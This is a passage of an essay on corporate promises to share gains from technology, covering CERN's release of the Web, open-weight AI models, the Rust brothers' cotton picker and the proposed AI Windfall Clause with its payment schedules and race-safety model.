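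Mark Fischetti, who co-wrote *Weaving the Web*, says in Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today* that groups such as NCSA were trying to monopolise the Web, and that Berners-Lee and CERN released it to stop them. Putting the code in the public domain was an odd way to do that, since it let would-be monopolists use the code without conditions. The reason CERN gave at the time was compatibility. In *World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain*, Berners-Lee (1993) wrote that a shared core of free software would save people from having to "reinvent the wheel". If every developer had written a separate version, the programs might not have worked together, and the Web would have been less useful to CERN's own physicists.

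### What CERN and Berners-Lee gave up

CERN probably had no large gain to renounce. Goldstein (2013), in *The Single Most Valuable Document In The History Of The World Wide Web*, asked Mark Lemley, an intellectual property expert at Stanford, whether anyone could have patented the Web. Lemley thought it "entirely possible". But Berners-Lee had announced the software publicly on August 6, 1991, so by April 1993 it was almost certainly too late to file for a patent, even with the one-year grace period in American law.

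That left copyright, which protects a particular program but does not stop others from writing one that does the same job. More than 14 browsers existed by May 1993, and people outside CERN had written most of them. According to iRights.info, CERN's managers once considered charging 100 to 200 Swiss francs per software package, but concluded that with so few users the fees would not cover the cost of collection. Even 10,000 sales at 200 francs would have brought in only 2 million francs, when CERN's annual budget was around 900 million.

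Berners-Lee made a similar point in 2008, when he said that a Web with a price would have had "some sort of market share alongside services like AOL and Compuserve", according to eldavojohn's Slashdot post *Berners-Lee Claims Web "Still In Infancy"*. That share might have been worth a lot. AOL's market value passed $150 billion by 2000, but by then it was selling subscribers access to the Web, which AOL got for free.

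CERN, not Berners-Lee, had the right to decide whether the Web would be free. "Obviously the rights belonged to CERN," Cailliau writes in *Twenty years of a free and open www*. But CERN was not entirely free to charge, because its founding Convention of 1953 requires the results of its work to be "published or otherwise made generally available". CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) argues that the release followed from this rule, and that CERN would do the same again even knowing what the Web became. It is plausible that the release followed from the rule. The January price list is a reason to doubt that CERN would do the same again, since the Convention had not stopped it from planning to charge when the Web was worth very little.

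CERN also did not know how large the gain might be, because there were only about 70 web servers in the world. It is hard to see that CERN lost anything overall from the release, which gave its physicists a better information system that other people would help maintain. In 1994 CERN committed to building the Large Hadron Collider, which left little room for work on the Web. The release was therefore mostly strategic openness, although CERN's tradition of publishing made the choice easier.

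Berners-Lee and Cailliau considered buying the rights to the Web from CERN for a lump sum and starting a company. Cailliau was more inclined to do it, and when Berners-Lee asked whether he wanted to be rich, he said it would help. They decided against it, partly because they cared more about making something useful and partly because they would have had to compete with established networks while relying on an internet that few people outside universities had heard of.

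Berners-Lee still had a chance to make a fortune after the release, because anyone could start a company based on the free Web. Marc Andreessen, who had helped write Mosaic, co-founded the browser company Netscape in 1994. At the end of its first day of trading, in August 1995, Netscape was worth almost $3 billion and Andreessen's shares about $58 million. Berners-Lee went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1994 to set up the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops the Web's standards. He could surely have joined or founded a start-up instead. Like Bogle at Vanguard, he gave up a real but unknown sum by staying with an organisation that could not make him rich.

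In 2025 Berners-Lee wrote in The Guardian that his vision had been based on "sharing, not exploitation", according to iRights.info. He said the Web needed everyone to contribute, so he could not have asked people to "pay for each search or upload". This is the network argument again, and the history mostly supports it. But his views in 1993 were less settled than this account suggests. Under the January draft, many readers would have had to pay for a browser, though not for searches or uploads.

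He also finds it "hard to imagine a big tech company agreeing" to share the Web for no commercial reward, according to TechRadar's *35 years ago today, the World Wide Web changed our lives forever*. He is probably right, but big technology companies often give software away, including some of their AI models, when there is a commercial reward.

### Why AI developers publish weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published.

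Meta, which owns Facebook, did the most to make such models common. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, a language model that most companies could use commercially for free. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, explained the reasoning in an open letter a year later. Meta earns its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so publishing them cost it little revenue. It did not want to rely on a competitor's AI as its phone apps rely on Apple. Meta could also use any tools that outside programmers built for Llama. It had already saved billions by publishing its designs for servers and data centres, which became an industry standard and made the equipment cheaper.

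Meta kept the training data, its users' data and its advertising business. Under its licence, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out also had to ask Meta for permission to use the model. That covered only a handful of companies, most of them Meta's largest rivals.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, had other reasons. In January 2025 it published R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many reasoning tests, under a licence that allowed almost any use. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives a developer only a temporary advantage. He considered his staff the company's real asset and thought publishing earned respect and attracted talent. Publishing also won DeepSeek foreign users who would not send their data to a Chinese company but could run R1 on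 their own computers.

| Developer | Weights published | What it kept | Main source of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Llama models | Training data, user data, advertising systems | Advertising |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 and later models | Training data, most training code | Paid access to its models |
| Alibaba | Most Qwen models | Some of the largest, such as Qwen3-Max | Online shopping and cloud computing |
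| NVIDIA | Nemotron models | Chip designs | Chips |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (2025) | GPT-5 and its other leading models | Subscriptions and paid access |

Most of these companies sell something that people need more of when good models are free. Alibaba rents out computers and NVIDIA sells chips, so both gain when more people run models. This is not strictly a network effect. The Web was useless without other people's pages, but one person can get plenty of work out of Llama even if nobody else uses it. Popularity still helps a model, because programmers write tools for it and learn how it behaves, but a developer can charge for access without making its product useless.

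### Who has pulled back

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and then released no open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing its weights. The French company Mistral became known for its open models, kept its best one closed in February 2024, and returned to an open licence for its largest model in December 2025. Alibaba has sold access to some of its strongest models while giving away smaller ones.

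Meta's retreat is the most informative, because Zuckerberg had described in advance what might cause it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that publishing would become a trickier economic decision if the model itself became the product. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, in April 2026 without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open future versions.

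Companies may withhold model weights for safety as well as profit. A company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove the safeguards, so publishing becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. OpenAI initially cited the risk of misuse as its reason for withholding GPT-2. Outsiders can rarely tell whether safety or profit mattered more, since a very capable model is usually both more dangerous to publish and more profitable to keep private.

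These releases are weak evidence that a developer would share its profits after taking the lead. A company that is behind gives away copies of a file and gains users, recruits and cheaper suppliers, while hurting rivals that depend on selling access. A company earning a windfall would already have the users, and it would be giving away cash. A model's weights can also be out of date within a year, whereas browsers still use the standards that Berners-Lee designed more than thirty years ago. A developer that publishes this year's model therefore gives up very little of what it might earn later.

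DeepSeek is a partial exception. It kept publishing its models through 2025, after R1 made it famous and it could presumably have charged more. That suggests Liang meant what he said. But DeepSeek was still behind the leading American laboratories, so it also had competitive reasons to publish them.

AlphaFold is a better counterexample, because its developer was far ahead. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins much more accurately than any other system. The company published the code and weights in 2021, and in early 2022 it allowed commercial use of the weights too. It placed more restrictions on AlphaFold 3, which can also predict how proteins bind to potential drugs. DeepMind announced that model in May 2024 without releasing the code. After scientists protested, it released the code and weights that November, but only for non-commercial use. By then its sister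 company, Isomorphic Labs, had contracts to design drugs for Eli Lilly and Novartis.

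## Competition from rivals who promise nothing: the Rust cotton picker

Competition made CERN and DeepSeek more generous, because giving their work away gained them users. John and Mack Rust, brothers from Texas who built a cotton-picking machine in the 1930s, wanted to be generous to the farm workers it would replace, who would never be their customers. They looked for a way to sell the machine that would protect those workers, and they meant to leave the profits to a foundation. Their company collapsed before it made any profits, and two manufacturers that had promised the workers nothing, International Harvester and John Deere, took over the market.

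### A machine with wet fingers

John Rust was born in 1892 and picked cotton as a child. His parents died when he was sixteen, and he became a travelling farm hand and a socialist. In 1928 he stood for the US Senate in Texas as the Communist candidate and received 114 votes. That year he also applied for a patent on a cotton picker, and his younger brother Mack, an engineer who had worked at General Electric, joined him.

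Farmers had been cutting wheat by machine for about a century, but cotton was much harder. The bolls on a plant open at different times, so a machine has to pass over the same plants more than once without damaging them, and any leaves or twigs it picks up lower the price of the cotton. The most promising design used spindles, rotating rods that reach into the plant and wind up the fibres. Barbed spindles gripped the cotton but did not release it, while smooth ones released it easily but gripped badly. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* describes John Rust lying in bed one night in 1927 and remembering how cotton used to stick to his fingers in the morning dew. He got up, licked a nail, twirled it in some cotton and found that a wet, smooth spindle could both grip and release the cotton.

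In 1931, at Waco, the brothers' machine became the first to pick a whole bale in a day. A bale is 500 pounds of cleaned cotton, or about 1,500 pounds as picked, because two thirds of the picked weight is seed. A hand picker gathered about 100 pounds a day, so the machine did the work of 15 people. *Rust and Boll*, an essay by the journalist Dylan Matthews comparing the brothers with today's AI companies, says the 1931 machine was 75 times as fast as a person, but that figure fits a trial in Mississippi two years later, when an improved version picked five bales in a day. At a public demonstration in August 1936, the machine picked 400 pounds in an hour, according to Time's *Picker Problems*. Over a ten-hour day, that would be the work of 40 people.

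The brothers expected mass unemployment if they simply sold the machine. Most Southern cotton workers were sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's fields in return for part of the crop. John told Time in 1935 that selling it in the usual way would put 75% of the workers in sharecropping country out of a job, and added, "We are not willing that this should happen." Edward Crump, the political boss of Memphis, wanted Tennessee to ban the machine, and a Mississippi newspaper wanted it sunk in the river along with its blueprints.

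### From leases to a foundation

The Rusts first offered "marketing control" of the picker to the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union, which represented black and white sharecroppers. This would presumably have let the people most at risk from the machine decide who could buy one. The union could not afford to accept, and the brothers left the offer open. John also hoped that state and federal governments would help introduce the picker and use part of the profits to insure disabled and elderly people, but that partnership never happened.

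The Rusts next proposed to lease the machines instead of selling them. A planter who wanted one would have to pay a minimum wage, limit working hours, employ no children and allow workers to bargain collectively. If the planter broke the agreement, the Rusts would take the machine back.

Robert Kenneth Straus, who profiled the brothers for Harper's in 1936, warned, as Matthews recounts, that their conditions would create demand for another company's picker that came without conditions. Suppose a picker saves a planter $2,000 a year and the Rusts' conditions cost the planter $800 a year in higher wages. If nobody else makes a picker, the planter will pay up to $1,200 a year to lease one. Then a rival offers an equally good machine for $1,000 a year with no conditions. The planter would come out $1,000 ahead with the rival, so the Rusts can charge no more than $200 to match that. If each machine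 costs $600 a year to build and maintain, the rival makes $400 on it and the Rusts lose $400.

The University of Toronto had avoided this difficulty with insulin because manufacturers needed its licence. The Rusts eventually held 47 patents, but these did not stop other firms from building pickers with a different kind of spindle. Even the wet spindle may have been free for anyone to use. A reader from Mississippi wrote in Time's *Letters, Apr. 6, 1936* (1936) that earlier inventors had used it and that its patent had long since expired. Planters could also refuse the lease and keep hiring people, which was very cheap. Invention & Technology blames the plan's failure on the planters, who felt they needed every advantage they could get in the Depression.

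Science News' *Rust Brothers Change Original Plan to Lease Cotton-Pickers* (1937) reported in December that the brothers had changed the plan. In August 1938 they announced the Rust Foundation, which was meant to own all their patents and all the shares in their company, and to spend the profits on retraining and supporting workers who lost their jobs to the machine. The Manawatu Standard's *American Invention* (1938), published in New Zealand, reported that the inventors would receive only ten times the wage of the lowest-paid worker in their factory. The first federal minimum wage, 25 cents an hour, took effect that October. Ten times that would have given each brother about $5,700 a year for a 44-hour week, or roughly $130,000 in today's money.

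The foundation avoided the problem with the leases. Planters do not care where a manufacturer's profits go, so they would have paid the same price for the same machine, with no conditions. But a company owned entirely by a foundation cannot raise money by selling shares, and the Rusts badly needed it.

### Why the company failed

Relatives, friends and a New Orleans radio teacher put up just under $30,000 for the Rusts' early machines. International Harvester spent $5.25 million over two decades on its own picker, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *John Daniel Rust (1892–1954)*. The Rusts found more backers in Memphis and promised to have 500 machines ready for the 1937 harvest, but by September 1936 they had made only ten. They had sold two of those to the Soviet Union, where John went to show farmers how to use them.

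The picker was also a poor bargain for planters. In the late 1930s they paid hand pickers about 60 cents per 100 pounds, or $9 a bale. Time put the machine's running cost at $1 an hour, or $3.75 a bale at the speed of the 1936 demonstration. But people who watched the demonstration estimated that leaves and stains would lower the price of each bale by $3 to $7. That would cancel most or all of the saving, even before counting the price of the machine and the cotton it left in the field.

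The picker was not durable either. Gum built up on the spindles, the tracks that drove them wore out, and bent spindles hit their guards. In 1939 the brothers tried to build just six machines and did not have them ready for the harvest. The historian Donald Holley, whom Matthews quotes, blames John's perfectionism as well as the lack of money. John thought the design was at fault and did not want to put it into production. In 1940 the brothers sold their workshop equipment. They then failed to pay a state tax, and the company lost its charter. Mack moved to Arizona.

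International Harvester announced a commercial picker in December 1942. Its spindles were wet, like the Rusts', but also barbed, and its engineers had found a way to get the cotton off them. John Rust had considered barbs and decided they would never work. The company had also mounted the picker on a tractor that drove backwards down the rows, so the picker reached the plants before the wheels could knock the cotton off. In 1944 its machines harvested the first commercial cotton crop grown entirely by machine, near Clarksdale, Mississippi. Time's *Cotton Milestone* reported that Rust was testing an improved picker in the same area. Wartime steel shortages held up mass production until International Harvester opened a factory in Memphis in 1948. Deere followed in 1950.

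John eventually made money. He redesigned his picker in 1943 and licensed it to Allis-Chalmers, a large farm machinery maker, and later to Ben Pearson, an Arkansas company best known for bows and arrows. By his estimate, the two companies had made about 3,500 Rust pickers by 1953, while International Harvester had sold 8,857. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas says he became wealthy, repaid his early backers and set up college scholarships. He did not revive the foundation, and he seems to have behaved much like other generous rich people, keeping his fortune and giving some of it away. He was in his fifties by then and had lived for years on almost nothing, so this does not prove that the 1938 plan was insincere. But he never gave up the gain he had talked about giving up, and his promise fails the test of availability because there were no profits to hand over in the 1930s.

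### What happened to the cotton workers

The catastrophe the brothers feared did not arrive in the 1930s or 1940s, but their promises were not the reason. Many sharecroppers lost their land before anyone could buy pickers in quantity. From 1933 the federal government paid planters to grow less cotton, and planters who needed fewer workers dismissed tenants. In the Mississippi Delta, tenants farmed 81.9% of the cropland in 1930 and 58.2% in 1940.

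The war then drew workers into the army and the factories. Picking wages in Mississippi rose from 57 cents per 100 pounds in 1940 to $2.80 in 1948. International Harvester's analysts had calculated that machines became cheaper than hand picking when wages reached about $2.50, so planters began to want the machines just as workers were becoming scarce. Many black Southerners had left farming by then. Agriculture employed only 31% of the South's black workers in 1950, according to *Second Emancipation* (Heinicke 2002), a review of Holley's book on the cotton picker.

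Machines also took over gradually, going from 10% of the American cotton harvest in 1951 to 90% about sixteen years later (Heinicke and Grove 2008, *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*). In 1967 Congress extended the minimum wage to farm workers, which priced most of the remaining hand pickers out of the market.

Matthews concludes that the calamity never materialised. The sudden mass unemployment predicted in 1935 did not happen, but economists disagree about why hand picking declined after 1948. Peterson and Kislev (1986) attributed 79% of the decline to better wages elsewhere and only 21% to cheaper machines. On this view, most workers left for something better. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, object that picking wages should then have risen as workers became harder to find, but they fell by 31% after inflation between 1949 and 1964. Using better data on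 the cost of hand and machine picking in twelve states, they estimate that cheaper machines caused half or more of the decline in hand picking, and higher wages in other industries at most about a quarter.

Part of the disagreement comes from the years covered. Peterson and Kislev started in 1930 and so included the war, when factories were competing for cotton workers. Grove and Heinicke studied the years when planters could buy the machines, so their estimate is the better guide to the machines' effect. Invention & Technology argues that there was no large surplus of labour, because picking wages held steady through the 1950s. But consumer prices rose by about 30% between 1949 and 1964, so a steady wage bought a good deal less by the end.

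The workers the Rust Foundation was supposed to help did lose their jobs, but ten or twenty years later than the brothers expected. The federal government paid for much of the research that mechanised cotton farming and, as Grove and Heinicke note, offered displaced workers almost no help.

### Do only winners get to share?

Matthews thinks idealistic AI companies face the same trap as the Rusts. He calls John Rust "Amodeian", after Dario Amodei, who founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and others and now runs it. Both men were technically gifted, had strong moral convictions, went into business with a sibling and experimented with unusual forms of ownership to keep their companies honest.

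Matthews argues that an idealistic company has to win first, because a company that loses to its competitors has no profits to share and no influence over how others use the technology. But high standards take money and time, which makes winning harder, so the company will come under pressure to relax them. His example is Anthropic, which has defended less strict policies on risk by saying that if it went too far alone, "we wouldn't be competitive". He infers that for-profit companies cannot do much good that would not have happened without them.

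The first part is hard to dispute, and the Rusts illustrate it well. They are much weaker evidence for the second part, because generosity did not ruin them. They had already missed their target of 500 machines a year and dropped the leases before they announced the foundation. Greedier brothers with the same spindles and $30,000, facing the same price for hand labour, would probably have gone bankrupt too. The Rusts' politics may have put off some investors, but the unreliable machine is enough to explain their failure.

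The changes in their plans before the bankruptcy support Matthews better. In about three years the brothers went from offering a union control over sales, to setting conditions for each customer, to selling the machine on ordinary terms and donating the profits. They made these changes before any competitor had a picker on the market, because they could see that one might come. But they did not plan to keep more for themselves. The 1938 plan would have taken nearly their whole fortune, a larger personal sacrifice than any of their other plans required.

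Competition seems to put much more pressure on promises that affect the product than on promises about who gets the profits. Anthropic's risk policies resemble the leases, since testing a model for longer or refusing some uses of it can send customers to a less careful company. A founder's promise to give away shares, such as the one Anthropic's founders have made, does not make the model slower or more expensive. A limit on what investors can earn falls between these, because customers would not notice it, but a company that needs billions of dollars for computers might lose investors to a rival that offers unlimited returns.

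A company that is far enough ahead can also afford conditions that would ruin an ordinary one. In the earlier example, suppose the Rusts' machine had been better than the rival's and saved the planter $3,000 a year instead of $2,000. They could then have charged $1,200, kept all their conditions and made $600 on each machine, which is more than the rival's $400. The extra $1,000 in savings would have covered the $800 cost of fair wages. Matthews is therefore too pessimistic in treating the conflict as permanent, since it depends on how large the lead is and how long it lasts. This may discourage AI developers, because their leads have often lasted only months, and a company that expects competitors to catch up has a reason to save its money for the next model.

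Volvo and Vanguard, discussed earlier, also count against his broader conclusion. Volvo went on selling cars after sharing its seat belt, and Vanguard grew because its generosity went to its own customers. The Rusts' generosity could not have won them business this way, because they wanted to help sharecroppers and their buyers were planters. An AI company that cuts its prices can expect more business, as Vanguard did, but one that promises its profits to people who have lost their jobs to AI is helping people who may never buy anything from it.

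## Timing: promising to share profits before they exist

The Rust brothers promised to give away nearly all their profits before they had any, but John Rust kept most of the money he later made. Perhaps people find it easier to give up a gain before they have it. If so, it is better to ask AI companies to share a windfall before any of them earns one.

Lawyers and economists call this an ex ante commitment, a promise people make before anyone knows whether a gain will come or who will get it. Such a promise costs less than a gift of cash and may also hurt less, since most people mind losing what they have more than missing what they never had. In experiments published in 2019, Christian Kellner, David Reinstein and Gerhard Riener found that people who could promise part of a prize before they knew whether they had won it promised more than actual winners gave. The prizes were small, though,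 and researchers can't offer prizes as large as an AGI windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues cite such research in their 2020 report on the Windfall Clause. They concede that the findings may not apply to companies, but think they could apply to the people who run them.

### From the common good principle to a contract

The EA Forum wiki entry *Windfall Clause* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea of promising to share AI profits before they exist. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligent AI only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He suggested that companies could start by adopting a windfall clause, which would distribute any annual profit above a very high ceiling, such as $1 trillion, to everyone in the world. He thought adopting the clause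 would cost a company almost nothing, because managers and investors did not plan around profits of that size.

O'Keefe and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, outlined a contract based on this suggestion. An AI company would sign it with a separate organisation, the distributor, which would receive the money and spend it for the common good. They wanted companies to sign before any had "a serious prospect" of a windfall.

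They left open who should get the money. Every country or every person might receive an equal share, or poorer countries might get more money or get it sooner.

### What a signatory would owe

The annual payment depends on the company's profit before tax as a share of gross world product. The schedule has brackets, like an income tax, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. A company would pay nothing on profit up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration.

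In the 2026 world economy of about $128 trillion, the schedule works out as follows.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Annual profit | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $128 billion | $0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | $256 billion | $1.3 billion | 0.5% |
| 1% | $1,280 billion | $11.5 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2,560 billion | $268 billion | 10.4% |
| 10% | $12,800 billion | $2,316 billion | 18.1% |

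A company exactly at the windfall threshold would therefore give away less than 1% of its profit, about the same share as a typical large American company already gives. The payments become substantial only above the threshold.

O'Keefe and colleagues work through an example set in 2060, using 2010 dollars. A company earns $5 trillion in profit in a world economy of $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). It therefore owes $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. Bostrom's version, which lets the company keep at most $1 trillion, would take $4 trillion.

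The brackets make the payment rise smoothly, so a company always keeps part of each extra dollar and has no reason to hold its profit just below a threshold. The 1% bracket makes a successful company start paying long before it earns a windfall. This gives the distributor practice with small sums, and it would make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound by the contract. When the report came out, only Aramco earned enough to owe anything. NVIDIA, with after-tax profit recently running at $250 billion a year, would now owe at least $1.2 billion.

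Basing payments on profit is a weakness. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading and would have owed nothing. A founder who sold shares that day would have paid only indirectly, if buyers offered less for a company with large future debts to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues see promise in tying payments to the company's market value instead. A company can't easily understate its market value without angering its shareholders, though under this approach it might owe money in a year when it made a loss.

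### How a cheap promise becomes expensive

Suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060, and that it would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. The cost of signing in 2019 is much lower than that, because the company will probably never pay and can invest its money while it waits. O'Keefe and colleagues discount future payments at 10% a year, roughly the return that investors in internet software companies expected:

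cost today = chance of a windfall × sum of (annual payment × 0.9^t) for every year t from 41 onwards

The sum is $64.9 billion. One percent of that is $649 million, about 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year.

Discounting at 10% usually means dividing by 1.1 for each year instead of multiplying by 0.9. This raises the cost to $1.08 billion, which a large technology company could still afford. The cost depends far more on the odds and the waiting time than on the discounting method.

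| Chance of a windfall | Years until it starts | Cost today, multiplying by 0.9 | Cost today, dividing by 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 41 | $0.65 billion | $1.08 billion |
| 10% | 41 | $6.5 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% | 10 | $17 billion | $21 billion |
| 10% | 10 | $170 billion | $207 billion |

With a 10% chance of a windfall and a ten-year wait, the same promise costs about $170 billion, or 260 times as much as in the original example. The higher chance multiplies the cost by 10, and the shorter wait multiplies it by 26. This estimate is probably too low, because the world economy will be smaller in ten years than in 2060, so a $5 trillion profit would be a larger share of it and the company would owe more.

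The company gives up just under 10% of its possible windfall whether it promises in 2019 or when the windfall is ten years away, but that possible windfall was worth much less in 2019. A 1% chance of $5 trillion a year from 2060 was worth only $6.7 billion then, while a 10% chance of the same income ten years away is worth $1.7 trillion. A promise costing $649 million would have taken 0.07% of Alphabet's value, which was around $900 billion at the end of 2019. A company whose share price depends almost entirely on the hope of a windfall would lose nearly 10% of its value by signing, however early it did so. Early promises therefore cost large companies with other businesses the smallest share of their value.

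The legal case for the clause also depends on timing. Many American companies register in Delaware, whose courts let directors give to charity if the gift is reasonable and could benefit the company. The courts use the federal limit on charitable tax deductions, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a rough guide. In the only Delaware case on this question, the court accepted a gift to a museum that the parties valued at between 7% and 17% of the company's net income. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. That would protect directors who signed when a windfall was a remote possibility more than those who signed when one was imminent. OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom than an ordinary company because both are public benefit corporations, which must pursue a social good as well as profit.

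### Precedents for an early promise

The most dramatic precedent in the 2020 report is Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium while the United States was developing the atomic bomb. In 1946 the company offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits.

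The company did try to share a real windfall from a new technology. But it already had the money, and it made the offer because it feared criticism and nationalisation, so the offer was more self-protection than renunciation. The fear was reasonable, since the independent Congo took over the company's mines about twenty years later. The case provides no evidence about early promises, but it does show the value of agreeing in advance on someone who will accept the money.

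Google is a better example. When it filed to go public in 2004, it said it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to a charitable foundation, and it followed through in 2005. That is good evidence that a technology company will keep a small promise.

Norway made a much larger commitment early. In 1990, its parliament passed a law creating an oil fund, six years before the government had a surplus to put in it. The fund now holds well over $1 trillion. But Norway could tax the oil companies, so it did not need them to share their profits voluntarily.

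Some American local governments already use windfall clauses when they subsidise sports arenas. If the team's owner later sells it for an unexpectedly high price, the public gets part of the money. The owner accepts this in return for the subsidy, just as drug companies accepted the University of Toronto's terms in return for an insulin licence. AI developers also want things from governments, including electricity for their data centres, so a government could try to make a similar deal with them.

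The closest match among individuals is the Founders Pledge, which binds technology entrepreneurs to give away a percentage of what they make when they sell their shares. It is stricter than the Giving Pledge, a non-binding promise by billionaires to donate more than half their wealth. The other corporate examples mostly involve ordinary profits. In the 1960s and 1970s, for instance, large American companies in an informal "5 percent club" gave that share of their pre-tax earnings to charity.

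### Evasion, enforcement and reluctant signatories

A company that owed $488 billion a year would have a strong reason to look for loopholes. It might move its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed, which O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits. It might also pay its shareholders before the distributor, but that would be illegal if the clause were a binding debt, because a company may pay dividends only from what remains after its liabilities.

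A signatory could not avoid the clause by selling its AI to a company outside the agreement, because the sale price counts as profit. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause will take a third of that, leaving the shareholders $2 trillion. If they instead sold the AI to an unbound buyer for $2.5 trillion, the clause would take a third of the sale price and leave them less than $1.7 trillion.

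These replies are sound, but they do not stop the people who build the AI from leaving. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and OpenAI's promises did not bind the new company. Researchers at a signatory could do the same when they saw a breakthrough coming. A signatory could also reduce its profit by paying its staff enormous salaries and bonuses, so the windfall would still go to a small group.

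Enforcement is the harder problem, because a company that owed a lot of money under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might outspend the distributor in court or bribe and threaten officials. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor shares in the company and access to any AI that would help the company win a lawsuit. They admit none of this would work if the rule of law broke down.

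O'Keefe and colleagues think some companies with a real chance of a windfall would sign, because refusing may be worse for them. If one company became immensely rich while many people lost their jobs, voters would demand heavy taxes or nationalisation. Signing would also bring goodwill immediately, while the payments would come much later. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than companies with a poor one. AI laboratories compete so fiercely for researchers that savings on this scale seem unlikely.

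The authors say the clause should not replace taxation and would let a fair, well-designed global tax supersede it. But they also tell companies that signing would lower the risk of "excessive" taxes. If a government dropped a 30% windfall tax because a company had promised 10%, the promise would leave the public worse off. The clause's main advantages over a tax are that it needs no political majority and that its money could go to other countries, whereas a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it.

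Investors might avoid a company that had promised to share its profits and fund a rival instead. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares and selling new investors shares with a prior claim on the profits. This would help the company raise money, but AI developers raise money constantly, and each new group of investors would leave less for everyone else.

Directors are supposed to protect shareholders' money, so the companies most willing to sign should be those least likely to earn a windfall. The 2020 report makes this point to reassure companies that signing would not look like a boast. It is also a reason to expect little money from the clause, unless companies sign before they can tell which of them will earn a windfall. The report warns that time is running out.

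### Signing as insurance against a dangerous race

Bova, Müller and Harack argue in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that companies have a different reason to sign, because sharing the profits would make the race to build advanced AI less dangerous for the competitors themselves.

Their model extends earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins the whole prize, worth 1. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If the winner causes no disaster, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At an enmity of 0 a firm does not mind losing, and at 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

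Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, one leads by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Its rival could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would give it at most a 20% chance of enjoying the prize. Accepting defeat gives the rival a 40% chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is worth the same, so it gains nothing by cutting safety to win. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would cut its safety and overtake. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

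Now suppose both firms have pledged part of the prize to good causes. They would rather keep the money, but they mind donating it less than they mind a rival having it. Say they rate the donation at 0.2 on the same scale as enmity. Losing is now less painful, so the rival has less reason to gamble and the leader can be more careful.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
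| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | about 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With 65% pledged, the leader gives away most of its winnings and is still much better off, because it no longer faces a 60% chance of losing everything. But the schedule in the 2020 report would take only about 10% of a $5 trillion profit, and in this example a 10% pledge barely reduces the danger.

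Bova and colleagues found that firms gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous, which happens when there are many competitors who are closely matched and hate to lose. In the two-firm race they treat as typical, firms that do not yet know who is ahead will agree to pledge the entire prize as long as they rate donations below about 0.4.

They also conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who leads, but their equations give reason to doubt this. A leader whose advantage is at least as large as enmity will be fully safe even without the clause, so the clause costs it money for no benefit. In the typical race, where enmity is 0.5 and each firm's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the leader's advantage is this large 56% of the time. A leader with a smaller advantage often prefers the clause to nothing but wants to weaken it. In the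 example above, it would rather pledge 65% than 100%.

Some of the model's assumptions also make signing look easier than it would be. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no signer has to worry, as the Rusts did, about a rival that promised nothing. In practice, American and Chinese laboratories and any newcomer would all have to agree. The model also assumes that the winner pays. By the time the payment is due, the race is over and the promise has already made it safer, so a selfish winner would gain nothing more by paying.

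### What developers had promised by late 2026

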